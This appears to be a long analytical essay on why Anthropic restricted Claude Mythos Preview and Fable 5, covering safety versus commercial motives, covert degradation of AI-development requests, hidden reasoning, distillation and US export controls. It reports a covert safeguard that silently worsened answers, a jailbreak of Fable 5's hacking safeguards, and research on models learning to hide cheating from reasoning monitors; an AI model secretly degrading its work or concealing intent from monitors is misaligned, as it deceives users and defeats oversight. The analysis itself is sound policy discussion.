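This freedom weakens the decision as a precedent, because Anthropic was more cautious than its rules required and nothing obliges it to be as cautious next time. But the footnote makes it harder to accuse the company of using its policy as an excuse. Anthropic told readers that the policy didn't apply, whereas a company looking for an excuse could have cited the policy vaguely and let them assume that it did.

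### Whether cheaper models could do the same

If any cheap model could do what Mythos Preview did, withholding it would protect nobody. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort used the flaws Anthropic had showcased to test whether cheap models could do the same. Fort had a commercial interest in the answer because he founded AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws.

Fort gave eight small or cheap models the part of the FreeBSD operating system that contained one of the flaws, with some context. All eight detected it, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Results were mixed for a subtler flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem, while Alibaba's Qwen3 32B classified the code as sound.

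These models were given a much easier task than Mythos Preview, because Fort had already picked out the faulty code for them. He acknowledges that the tests do not show open models finding and exploiting such flaws from start to finish. After a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort gave six models both versions, three times each. All six found the flaw in the faulty code every time, but only gpt-oss-120b correctly identified the repaired code as safe every time. Three models reported a flaw in the repaired code on every run, so their success with the faulty code is poor evidence that they understood it.

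Fort then tried to answer the objection about picking out the code. In *System Over Model*, he reports running cheap models across the entire core of both operating systems, where they found real flaws without being shown where to look. A second company, Vidoc Security, used models that were already on sale. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 found it in none of its three.

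*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* records that well-known security experts, including Bruce Schneier, cited Fort's first study. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that other AI tools had already scanned, also raised doubts. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the surge in discoveries after April may partly reflect how much more companies were spending on the search.

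Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting its release. They were most concerned that the model could combine several steps into a complete attack. Fort agrees that a model like Mythos Preview stands out from others in building exploits, though he expects the gap to narrow once other models have proper tools. His results therefore count much more against the idea that defenders need Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software than against the decision to keep it from attackers.

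OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a bigger problem for Anthropic's case. It completed AISI's company attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the version of Mythos Preview that AISI first reported on, and its public launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that the version Anthropic gave its partners was considerably better at exploits than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had also reserved unrestricted hacking access for vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). GPT-5.5 is therefore an example of a strong model released with safeguards, which raises the question of why Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview that way in April. Anthropic said its safeguards weren't ready, and an occasional missed request matters more when the model is better at attacks.

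### Publicity

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then announces, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Anthropic was giving away that same amount in Glasswing credits, although participants would have to pay once the preview ended. Altman conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. He runs Anthropic's main competitor, which released its own restricted hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, the same month.

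Observers with less at stake also noticed the publicity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) called "too dangerous to release" a great way to build buzz, but expected the caution to be warranted in this case. He cited maintainers of Linux and curl who had recently begun receiving many good AI-written reports of flaws. Their experience was with other models, and they had nothing to gain from promoting Anthropic's.

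Some critics compared the announcement with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The comparison is a fair warning about hype, but OpenAI did most of its measuring after it withheld GPT-2, whereas Anthropic had test results when it announced Mythos Preview. A government body soon published its own test results.

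Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes a draft announcement that leaked before the launch and warned that such models would outpace defenders. This suggests that Anthropic did not invent the danger at the last minute. However, Anthropic wrote the draft for publication, so it doesn't show the company's private reasoning.

Publicity alone doesn't explain well why Anthropic turned away nearly every customer for two months, unless it couldn't have served them anyway. Anthropic surely benefited from the publicity, and withholding the model made the warning more believable, but it could have had most of the attention by publishing the same results and selling a restricted version.

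### Scarce computing capacity

Ben Thompson made the best case that Anthropic didn't have enough chips for a general release, in *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, published in his business newsletter Stratechery. He argues that the cost that matters to an AI company is what else its chips could be doing. Anthropic was already short of capacity for its existing models, and users were complaining that Claude had got worse. Every chip that ran Mythos Preview would be unavailable for Opus. A general release would have made the shortage much worse, especially if it included subscribers who pay a flat fee.

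According to The Decoder, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough capacity to serve customers. The report cited several unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. It is the closest thing to inside evidence for any of the rival explanations, though readers can't judge how much those people knew about the decision.

*Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said safety was its only motive. The system card, however, describes the decision as "largely due to" the model's hacking skills. "Largely" may refer to other safety concerns, but it also allows for a reason that the company did not give.

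A shortage of chips would also explain why the terms let partners use the model for security work, where it was dangerous, but barred them from using it for ordinary work such as drafting contracts, where it mostly wasn't. Fear of hacking does not explain this, because if Anthropic only wanted to keep hackers out, it had little reason to stop a vetted bank from using the model for paperwork. There are also innocent explanations for the rule. Anthropic was paying for the credits and could reasonably want them spent on defence, and a bank that opened the model to all its staff would have more logins for a thief to steal.

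But a chip shortage doesn't explain which organisations Anthropic chose. If Anthropic had only wanted to ration its chips, it could have raised the price or capped each customer's use. Instead, it picked organisations whose software many others rely on, and gave money to open-source groups that would never be large customers.

### Price and distillation

Thompson also points out that the restriction limited Mythos Preview to companies that had a lot of money and were willing to spend it. The price was about five times that of Opus, but *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this may simply reflect the cost of running so large a model on the hardware Anthropic had. A company can also charge a high price without refusing to sell. The credits make high prices a weak explanation for the first few months, although they cost Anthropic less than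 their face value and may have won it some loyal customers.

There is a stronger case that Anthropic withheld the model to prevent distillation. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. Thompson believes the problem is real and argues that stopping it protects Anthropic's prices. A model available to about 50 known organisations is much harder to copy this way than one available to any paying customer.

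However, Anthropic did give access to Google, a competitor that trains its own frontier models, as a launch partner. The terms didn't allow Google to use Mythos Preview to train them, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have invited Google if its main fear had been imitation. There is no direct evidence that concern about distillation influenced the decision, so it is best regarded as a plausible additional reason.

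Thompson does not think these interests make the restriction wrong. He compares Anthropic's habit of promoting models by stressing their dangers to the boy who cried wolf, but notes that in the story a wolf did come. He argues that even if Mythos Preview wasn't a serious threat, a later model would be, so he supported using Mythos Preview to fix flaws before attackers could find them.

### The release of Fable 5

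On 2 June 2026, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a general release would need highly robust safeguards against hacking, which Anthropic and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June.

In April, Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. Nine weeks later, in June, it released Fable 5 behind classifiers. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Either the safeguards had improved a great deal, or Anthropic had been too cautious in April, was not cautious enough in June, or had not been entirely open about what it was waiting for.

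The two June announcements are hard to reconcile, since nobody develops and tests a new safeguard in a week. The 2 June post says that the difficulty lies in making safeguards both strong and precise enough, and Fable 5's were strong but imprecise, blocking a lot of harmless work. The most charitable reading is that Anthropic accepted more false alarms to release the model sooner, as it said it had done with the biology classifier. Even so, anyone who relied on the 2 June post would have expected a much longer wait.

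Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that he sympathised with cynics who saw the quick release as proof of scaremongering, though he could believe that the careful roll-out had been justified. Safeguards can fail, and the US government ordered access suspended within days over a reported way around them. Thompson thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their safety arguments, and that those arguments have repeatedly been good for business. If he is right, knowing whether the company was sincere won't show whether safety or business was the deciding reason for withholding the model.

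The June release makes it unlikely that Anthropic meant to reserve this level of ability for a few rich customers indefinitely. But the timing is consistent with a safety motive if the classifiers had just become good enough, and with a chip shortage if new chips had just arrived. It is also consistent with a fear of distillation, because Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against that too.

### Applying the five tests

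The timing supports Anthropic's explanation. Its staff began using an early version on 24 February, and Carlini and colleagues describe about a month of security testing before the April announcement. The system card says that the company chose the limited release "based on these findings". It doesn't say when Anthropic made that decision, or whether it had scheduled a general launch before the results came in.

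The stated reason fits the choice of partners well but fits the ban on ordinary work poorly. Withholding its best model cost Anthropic two months of general sales, but it may have lost very little if it had no spare chips to run the model for more customers.

*Consistency* raises few problems. Anthropic kept using the model internally, which is reasonable when the fear is that criminals will get it. Before giving staff wide access, it also spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage the company's own systems, which it had never done before. Anthropic set an *expiry* condition on the first day, which it had not done for the first Claude in 2022. But only Anthropic could decide when its safeguards were good enough, and a week before the release it was still saying that such safeguards didn't exist.

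The hacking results were probably a real reason for the restriction, and they would have been enough for a cautious company with plenty of chips to restrict the model. Of the other explanations, only a shortage of computing capacity could have led to much the same decision without those results. Concern about distillation may have strengthened the case for waiting. Publicity and high prices look more like benefits of the decision than causes of it.

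Anthropic's launch plan from before the February tests, and its forecast of how many chips it would have in April and June, could best separate the two main explanations. If the plan had a general launch in April, with chips set aside for it, and managers cancelled it after seeing the exploit results, then safety research caused the restriction. If the plan already put the general launch in June because the chips would arrive then, Anthropic used the research to explain the delay and perhaps to choose partners, but the research did not cause the delay. Test results for the classifiers from April to June would show whether they improved enough to justify the general release, or whether Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards it could have used two months earlier.

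## When does a safety restriction protect a developer from competition?

Anthropic said it withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of hacking, and hackers are not its competitors. But one of the safeguards in Fable 5 was aimed at people who build AI models, many of whom do compete with Anthropic. If a restriction like that works, it protects the developer from competition, whatever the motive. It is easier to check whether the danger could have been addressed by a narrower restriction that shut out fewer people than to determine the motive.

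### What Fable 5 did with requests about AI development

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its 319-page system card included a paragraph on "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. The paragraph gave three examples: pretraining pipelines, which feed text to a model in the first and largest stage of training; the infrastructure that spreads training across many chips; and chip design. Anthropic rewrote the paragraph two days later, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording.

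When the system detected such a request, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer worse. The company said it could do this by altering the prompt before the model read it, by using steering vectors to push the model's activations in a chosen direction while it wrote, or by using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. Users weren't told, and unlike requests about hacking or biology, these requests weren't sent to a weaker model. An engineer who received bad advice about a training cluster might have spent days looking for a mistake of their own.

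Early prototypes unintentionally caused repeated reasoning failures in which the model appeared distressed, and Anthropic tracked this as a possible welfare problem. It reports that the version it launched did not increase the apparent distress.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures imply a heavy burden on a few customers. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations with average usage, the limit would apply to 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more requests than the average customer, so the true share is likely lower.

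### Anthropic's safety argument

Anthropic argued that faster progress in AI is itself a danger, because Claude could help developers with weaker safeguards build systems as risky as Anthropic's. The company's terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a written ban does little to stop developers who are willing to break it. A technical limit can slow those developers too, and they may also be the least careful about what they build.

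The system card contains a second argument, which drew much less attention. Claude could be misaligned and undermine research at another frontier developer. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but it can't monitor Claude on other companies' systems nearly as well as on its own. The limit reduces the risk by giving those companies less reason to use Fable 5 for important research. This argument would justify treating Anthropic's own use differently from a rival's. However, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 to the public despite knowing of the same risk, and it lists the limit as a protection only starting with Fable 5.

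Anthropic's test results give the main argument limited support. The company found that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. METR tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

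A model can still help a rival without doubling its speed. If Fable 5 made a competitor's engineers 20% faster, they would finish a year's work in ten months. But Anthropic published no estimate of how much Fable 5 would speed up anyone else. It had working exploits to support its concern about hacking, while its concern about acceleration rested on a forecast. It had already set out that forecast in a risk report in February, four months before the launch.

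### Why Anthropic didn't tell users

Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the backlash, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It also said that an invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, and that using one let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

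There is some sense in this. A refusal alerts users trying to get around the limit, who can then reword the request until the refusals stop. A slightly worse answer doesn't give them that signal. But the same is true of hacking and biology, where Anthropic did notify users, even though someone who got past those safeguards could do more immediate harm. Perhaps the only difference was that Anthropic had spent longer on its classifiers for weapons and hacking and had them ready.

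The secrecy lasted about a day. On 10 June Anthropic said it would make the limit visible and handle flagged requests the same way as those about hacking and biology. It apologised and told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company warned users they might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. Anthropic could evidently accept a visible but less precise safeguard once it had to, so secrecy was convenient but not necessary for releasing the model.

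### The critics' objections

Nathan Lambert, who had recently led work on open models at the research institute Ai2, objected mainly to the deception. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that the filters on hacking and biology were within Anthropic's rights, although they could frustrate users, because the company was open about them. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic had not built an ordinary classifier for AI research if safety was non-negotiable, and this inconsistency led him to see the measure as a defence of the company's market position. After the reversal, he credited Anthropic with quickly addressing a key concern but wrote that the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

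Lambert is right about the deception, although the public knew about it only because Anthropic had disclosed it in a paragraph on page 13 of the system card. A company that wanted to sabotage its rivals in secret would have left that paragraph out. Still, a user who read it could not have told which of their own answers Anthropic had weakened.

Hidden limits also undermine outside testing. Researchers who measured Fable 5's ability to do AI research could have unknowingly tested a deliberately weakened model, and might have underestimated what the full model could do for Anthropic. Testers can account for a safeguard they can see. Anthropic reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88%, and that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. The safeguards probably account for much of that gap, but if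 they had been hidden, the lower score would have looked like a lack of ability.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, worried about the credibility of safety claims in general. He wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Unlike Lambert's objection, this one would hold even if Anthropic's concern were genuine. If a developer uses the word "safety" for limits on both bioweapons and its rivals, people who distrust the limit on rivals have a reason to doubt the limit on bioweapons.

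Jeremy Howard of fast.ai thought the rule would increase the danger it was meant to reduce. He argued that Anthropic, the leading developer, would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would advance and power would become more concentrated. He proposed that only the top-ranked lab should stop using its best model for that research. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his claim that "by definition" the frontier would then stop advancing.

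That doesn't follow, because the second-ranked lab could use the model to overtake the first, which would move the frontier. Howard's proposal would narrow the leader's advantage without necessarily slowing the field. His criticism of Anthropic's conduct is much stronger, because a company worried about the overall pace of AI development has to count its own contribution. Anthropic's best answer is that a careful developer needs to stay at the frontier to study the risks and influence others. This may be true, but it also gives a company a reason to protect its lead, so it can't show that the limit is about safety and not competition.

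Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected to the concentration of these abilities in itself. He argued that such concentration slows scientific progress and is bad for humanity on balance, citing cancer and Alzheimer's research. The AI development limit covered less than these examples suggest, since most medical researchers don't build training clusters or design chips. The examples fit Fable 5's biology classifier better.

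Even Mowshowitz, who considered the limit legitimate, called the hidden version a serious mistake. Willison welcomed the change and said it would be much better to drop the category of refusals entirely.

### What Anthropic kept

Anthropic kept the rule after the reversal and added new reasons for it. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company's terms prohibit customers from using its models to build competing systems and that this restriction is standard across the industry. The company also cited national security. It said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that it did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips.

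These reasons support limits of different scope, and only the ban on competing models covers every rival equally. National security might justify refusing to improve chips made by Chinese companies, but it doesn't explain why an American university or a British start-up can't get help with a training cluster. Concern about weak safeguards would justify restricting careless developers in any country, but not careful ones.

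The limit also remained after Fable 5's suspension under an export-control ban, which the Trump administration later lifted, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. In October 2026 it still applied to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists as examples training infrastructure, chip design and writing kernels (low-level programs that run on a chip) for "certain non-standard chips". The last example fits the national security argument better than anything in the original list, though Anthropic does not name the chips.

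By November, the company's documentation for programmers, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, listed AI development alongside its other grounds for refusal:

| Ground for refusal | How Anthropic defines it | Does the customer pay if the refusal comes before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | The request could enable cyber harm | No |
| Biology | The request could enable biological harm | Yes |
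| AI development | The request could help develop competing AI models, which the commercial terms restrict | Yes |
| Extracting reasoning | The request asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes |

Anthropic defines the hacking and biology categories by the harm that could result, but the AI development category by competition. A customer who reads the AI development entry learns that the request might help a competitor, but nothing about danger. The entry is a short one in a technical manual, not a full statement of policy, and Anthropic may have chosen the wording because its contracts already contained the rule. Anthropic says it charges for some refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose those categories because they have few false positives. It also acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger a refusal, so some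 customers will pay for requests that Anthropic had no reason to block.

The documentation covers several newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and category, and does not list which requests each model refuses.

Researchers have no obvious way to get an exemption. The verification programmes that Anthropic describes for Mythos 5.1 are for security work and the life sciences, not AI development. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), which predates Fable 5, describes a scheme under which safety researchers could apply for free credits, usually $1,000. The scheme covered only standard models and gave no exemption from the usage policy.

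### A narrower limit on AI development

Anthropic's stated concern was that other developers might lack safeguards comparable to its own. It could have addressed this while excluding fewer people by exempting developers that had such safeguards. A developer might qualify by publishing a frontier safety framework, admitting outside evaluators and securing its model weights.

An ordinary identity check wouldn't be enough. It can help separate a security tester from a criminal, but a reckless AI developer may be a well-known company that would pass the check. Someone would have to assess the developer's safeguards, and Anthropic would be a poor choice because it would be assessing its competitors. An independent body could do this, though none had that role in June 2026. The lack of one is a fair defence of a broad temporary rule, but Anthropic did not say that the rule was temporary or what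 would end it.

An exemption like this would also fail if the danger is the overall pace of AI development, because careful developers add to that pace too. But a limit on outsiders alone would then be too narrow, because it would not cover Anthropic. The company therefore has to choose between a safety argument that would give access to some of its strongest competitors and one that would restrict its own researchers.

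Anthropic also gave up little business. By its own estimate, the limit affected very little traffic, and the customers it turned away were disproportionately potential competitors. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* interprets the rule as aimed at rivals, especially in China. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier that month, and investors pay for a lead that competitors can't easily close. Of Fable 5's safeguards, this one has the weakest evidence of danger behind it and the clearest commercial benefit.

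### Hidden reasoning text

OpenAI had weighed both safety and competition two years earlier, when it decided to hide a model's reasoning from users. The model, o1, was released in September 2024 and writes out long working notes, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Users saw only a summary of these notes. OpenAI said it had considered user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw text.

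According to the monitoring argument, a developer can read a model's notes for signs that it plans to deceive someone. This works only if the notes reflect what the model is doing, so the developer shouldn't train the model to make them polite or acceptable. The notes may then contain things the developer doesn't want to show the public, so it hides them. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI later found support for the case against such training. In their 2025 experiments, a model penalised for writing down its intention to cheat often learned to cheat without writing it down.

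That is a good reason not to train the model to make its notes look acceptable, but a weaker reason to hide them from everyone. OpenAI can read the notes whether or not its customers can. It could have put them behind a warning, filtered out harmful passages, or shown them to approved researchers. When it published gpt-oss in August 2025, it included the full reasoning text and advised developers not to show it directly to their own users. That advice addresses the problem of unsuitable text, although a capable rival could easily ignore it.

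The competitive reason explains the wider secrecy better. Other developers can train a model on the notes, and the model learns more from them than from the final answers because the notes show how to reach those answers. OpenAI also became more open under competitive pressure. DeepSeek released R1 with visible reasoning in January 2025, and within weeks OpenAI was showing users more detailed summaries.

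Anthropic now refuses requests for Claude's internal reasoning too, and this affects people who aren't copying anything. Programmers commonly add a field for the model's reasoning to the output so they can check how a program reached its result, and Anthropic says this can trigger a refusal. Customers can still ask for a short explanation or a summary.

### Action against distillation

This text is worth protecting because others can use it for distillation. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distillation in February 2026, and OpenAI had made a similar complaint about one of them, DeepSeek, in January 2025. The safety argument is that a developer that copies a model this way can acquire its abilities without its safeguards.

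Lambert doubts parts of this account. He writes in Interconnects that Anthropic has not given enough facts to be fully believed, or explained why it can't prevent the copying. He has little sympathy for the companies if their Chinese rivals are only paying for answers, even if that breaks the companies' terms. He suspects, though he acknowledges he is guessing, that the copiers are instead tricking models into revealing their reasoning text, and that developers can't completely prevent this without making their models much less intelligent. If he is right, developers tolerate some distillation because stopping it would make their products worse, and they ask governments to act against the copiers.

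The safety case also depends on which model someone copies. Fable 5 sends most requests about hacking to Opus, so a rival that trains on Fable 5's answers will get few examples of Fable 5's best attacks. The rival will mostly get general skill at reasoning and programming, which may carry over into hacking but is also what makes the model valuable. Copying the less restricted Mythos 5 would be far more dangerous.

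A developer can stop bulk copying by closing the accounts responsible, which leaves everyone else's access unchanged. Anthropic's figures of 16 million exchanges from 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which one busy programmer could easily produce. Checking accounts one at a time would therefore miss much of the activity, but a developer could look for thousands of accounts that share payment details or send similar questions. Refusing every request for reasoning text is a broader restriction, and it is harder to defend on safety grounds unless closing those accounts has failed.

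### Terms against competing models

The ban on building competing models is the broadest of these restrictions and has the weakest link to safety. OpenAI's terms also forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. The ban applies to a developer's weakest model as well as its strongest. It covers even a harmless translation model if that model would compete with the developer's product, and it doesn't cover dangerous models that wouldn't compete.

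The ban also mainly affects people who obey contracts. A university or a start-up with lawyers will comply, but someone who opens thousands of fraudulent accounts has already decided not to. Anthropic made this point to justify enforcing the ban with a technical safeguard. The safeguard makes enforcement more effective, but the ban is still a commercial rule rather than a safety rule.

Developers have an ordinary business reason to ban customers from training competing models on their models' output. A developer that spends billions on a model can reasonably object when a customer uses it to build a cheap substitute, and the revenue may pay for safety research. But developers can make this argument without claiming any danger. If safety were the purpose, the terms could let customers train on the output as long as they kept equivalent safeguards on the new model and required the same of anyone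 who trained on that model's output. The terms could also forbid the transfer of particular abilities, such as building exploits, whether or not the new model competes with the developer's. Meta has already loosened such a ban. Its early Llama licences prohibited customers from using the models to improve other language models, but from Llama 3.1 in 2024 it allowed this if the new model's name began with "Llama".

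## What happened when the US government restricted models on safety grounds?

Until June 2026, American AI developers decided for themselves who could use their models. That month the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a third model. The government cited national security. Its main worry was that attackers could use such models to find and exploit software flaws, a concern Anthropic had raised in April about Claude Mythos Preview.

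The US government published very little of its reasoning for restricting models. Its restrictions might match the danger better than a developer's because it has no AI sales to protect, but it has other interests that could influence them.

| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump sets up pre-release review of models | Executive Order 14409, voluntary for developers |
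| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shuts both off worldwide | Export control letter |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Second letter from Commerce |
| 26 June | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | Government request |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day | Withdrawal of the June 12 restrictions |
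| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | Government "green light" |

### The executive order

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order states that nothing in its section on these measures authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

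The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts often described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model to themselves.

This closely resembles what Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, which it tested for hacking ability and gave to selected defenders first. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the order. That work would have started about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

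Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May. He postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Ten days after settling on a voluntary system, the administration used a compulsory one.

### The letter of 12 June

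Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm on a Friday, three days after it released Fable 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

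The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. They are quick because they skip most of the usual procedure.

The legal basis looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, didn't explain what military intelligence use the models enabled. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

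It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count, but only if doing so "releases" the technology. People who use Fable 5 get answers to their prompts but never see the weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is probably the risk of distillation, which Anthropic itself has often warned about. The essay responds that the rules also exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

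### The evidence

The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, says the letter gave no details of the security concern and the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic didn't deny that the safeguards had a gap, but argued that it was narrow and that other public models could do the same work. It also argued that recalling models over flaws like this would halt nearly every new release in the industry, because nobody can yet make a model that resists all attempts to bypass its safeguards.

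When Anthropic later tested this, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models it tried on the single exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. If these results are right, Amazon had shown that Fable 5 answered requests it was supposed to refuse, but not that it gave attackers anything new. Anthropic was defending its own product, though, and the public can't repeat the comparison without the Amazon report.

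The government gave its fullest account in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, testified to a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny a *Wall Street Journal* story that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, was responsible for such evaluations. No other department had reviewed the letter, and he said none needed to.

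CAISI's view would therefore matter a great deal, but little of it is public. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, says that days after the executive order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Anthropic writes that CAISI researchers have since tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the original safeguards before 12 June, it is hard to see why Commerce acted. But this is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view, and Anthropic doesn't say when they reached it.

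The two sides also dispute what Anthropic did when it learned of the problem. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the browser maker Mozilla, notes that Sacks accused the company of refusing to fix the flaw, while Anthropic said it had heard only a verbal account of something narrow. These accounts can both be true, contrary to what Krikorian says, because a company that considers a flaw trivial may well decline to fix it. In that case the two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and only the technical evidence could settle that.

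### How access came back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that the letter left the limits on Fable 5 in place. More than 100 American companies and agencies got access to Mythos 5, and Park (2026), in *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic’s Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs*, reports that their non-American employees could also use it.

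Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and a share of its computing capacity. Some of these promises extended work already under way. Even so, Anthropic made commitments covering its future models in response to a flaw it considered minor, which suggests that the letter gave the government a good deal of bargaining power.

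International members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launch. It thought it might have to stagger the release, but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it didn't expect the government to approve each customer. The Decoder reports that the push for a phased release came out of talks with two White House offices, and that Altman told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

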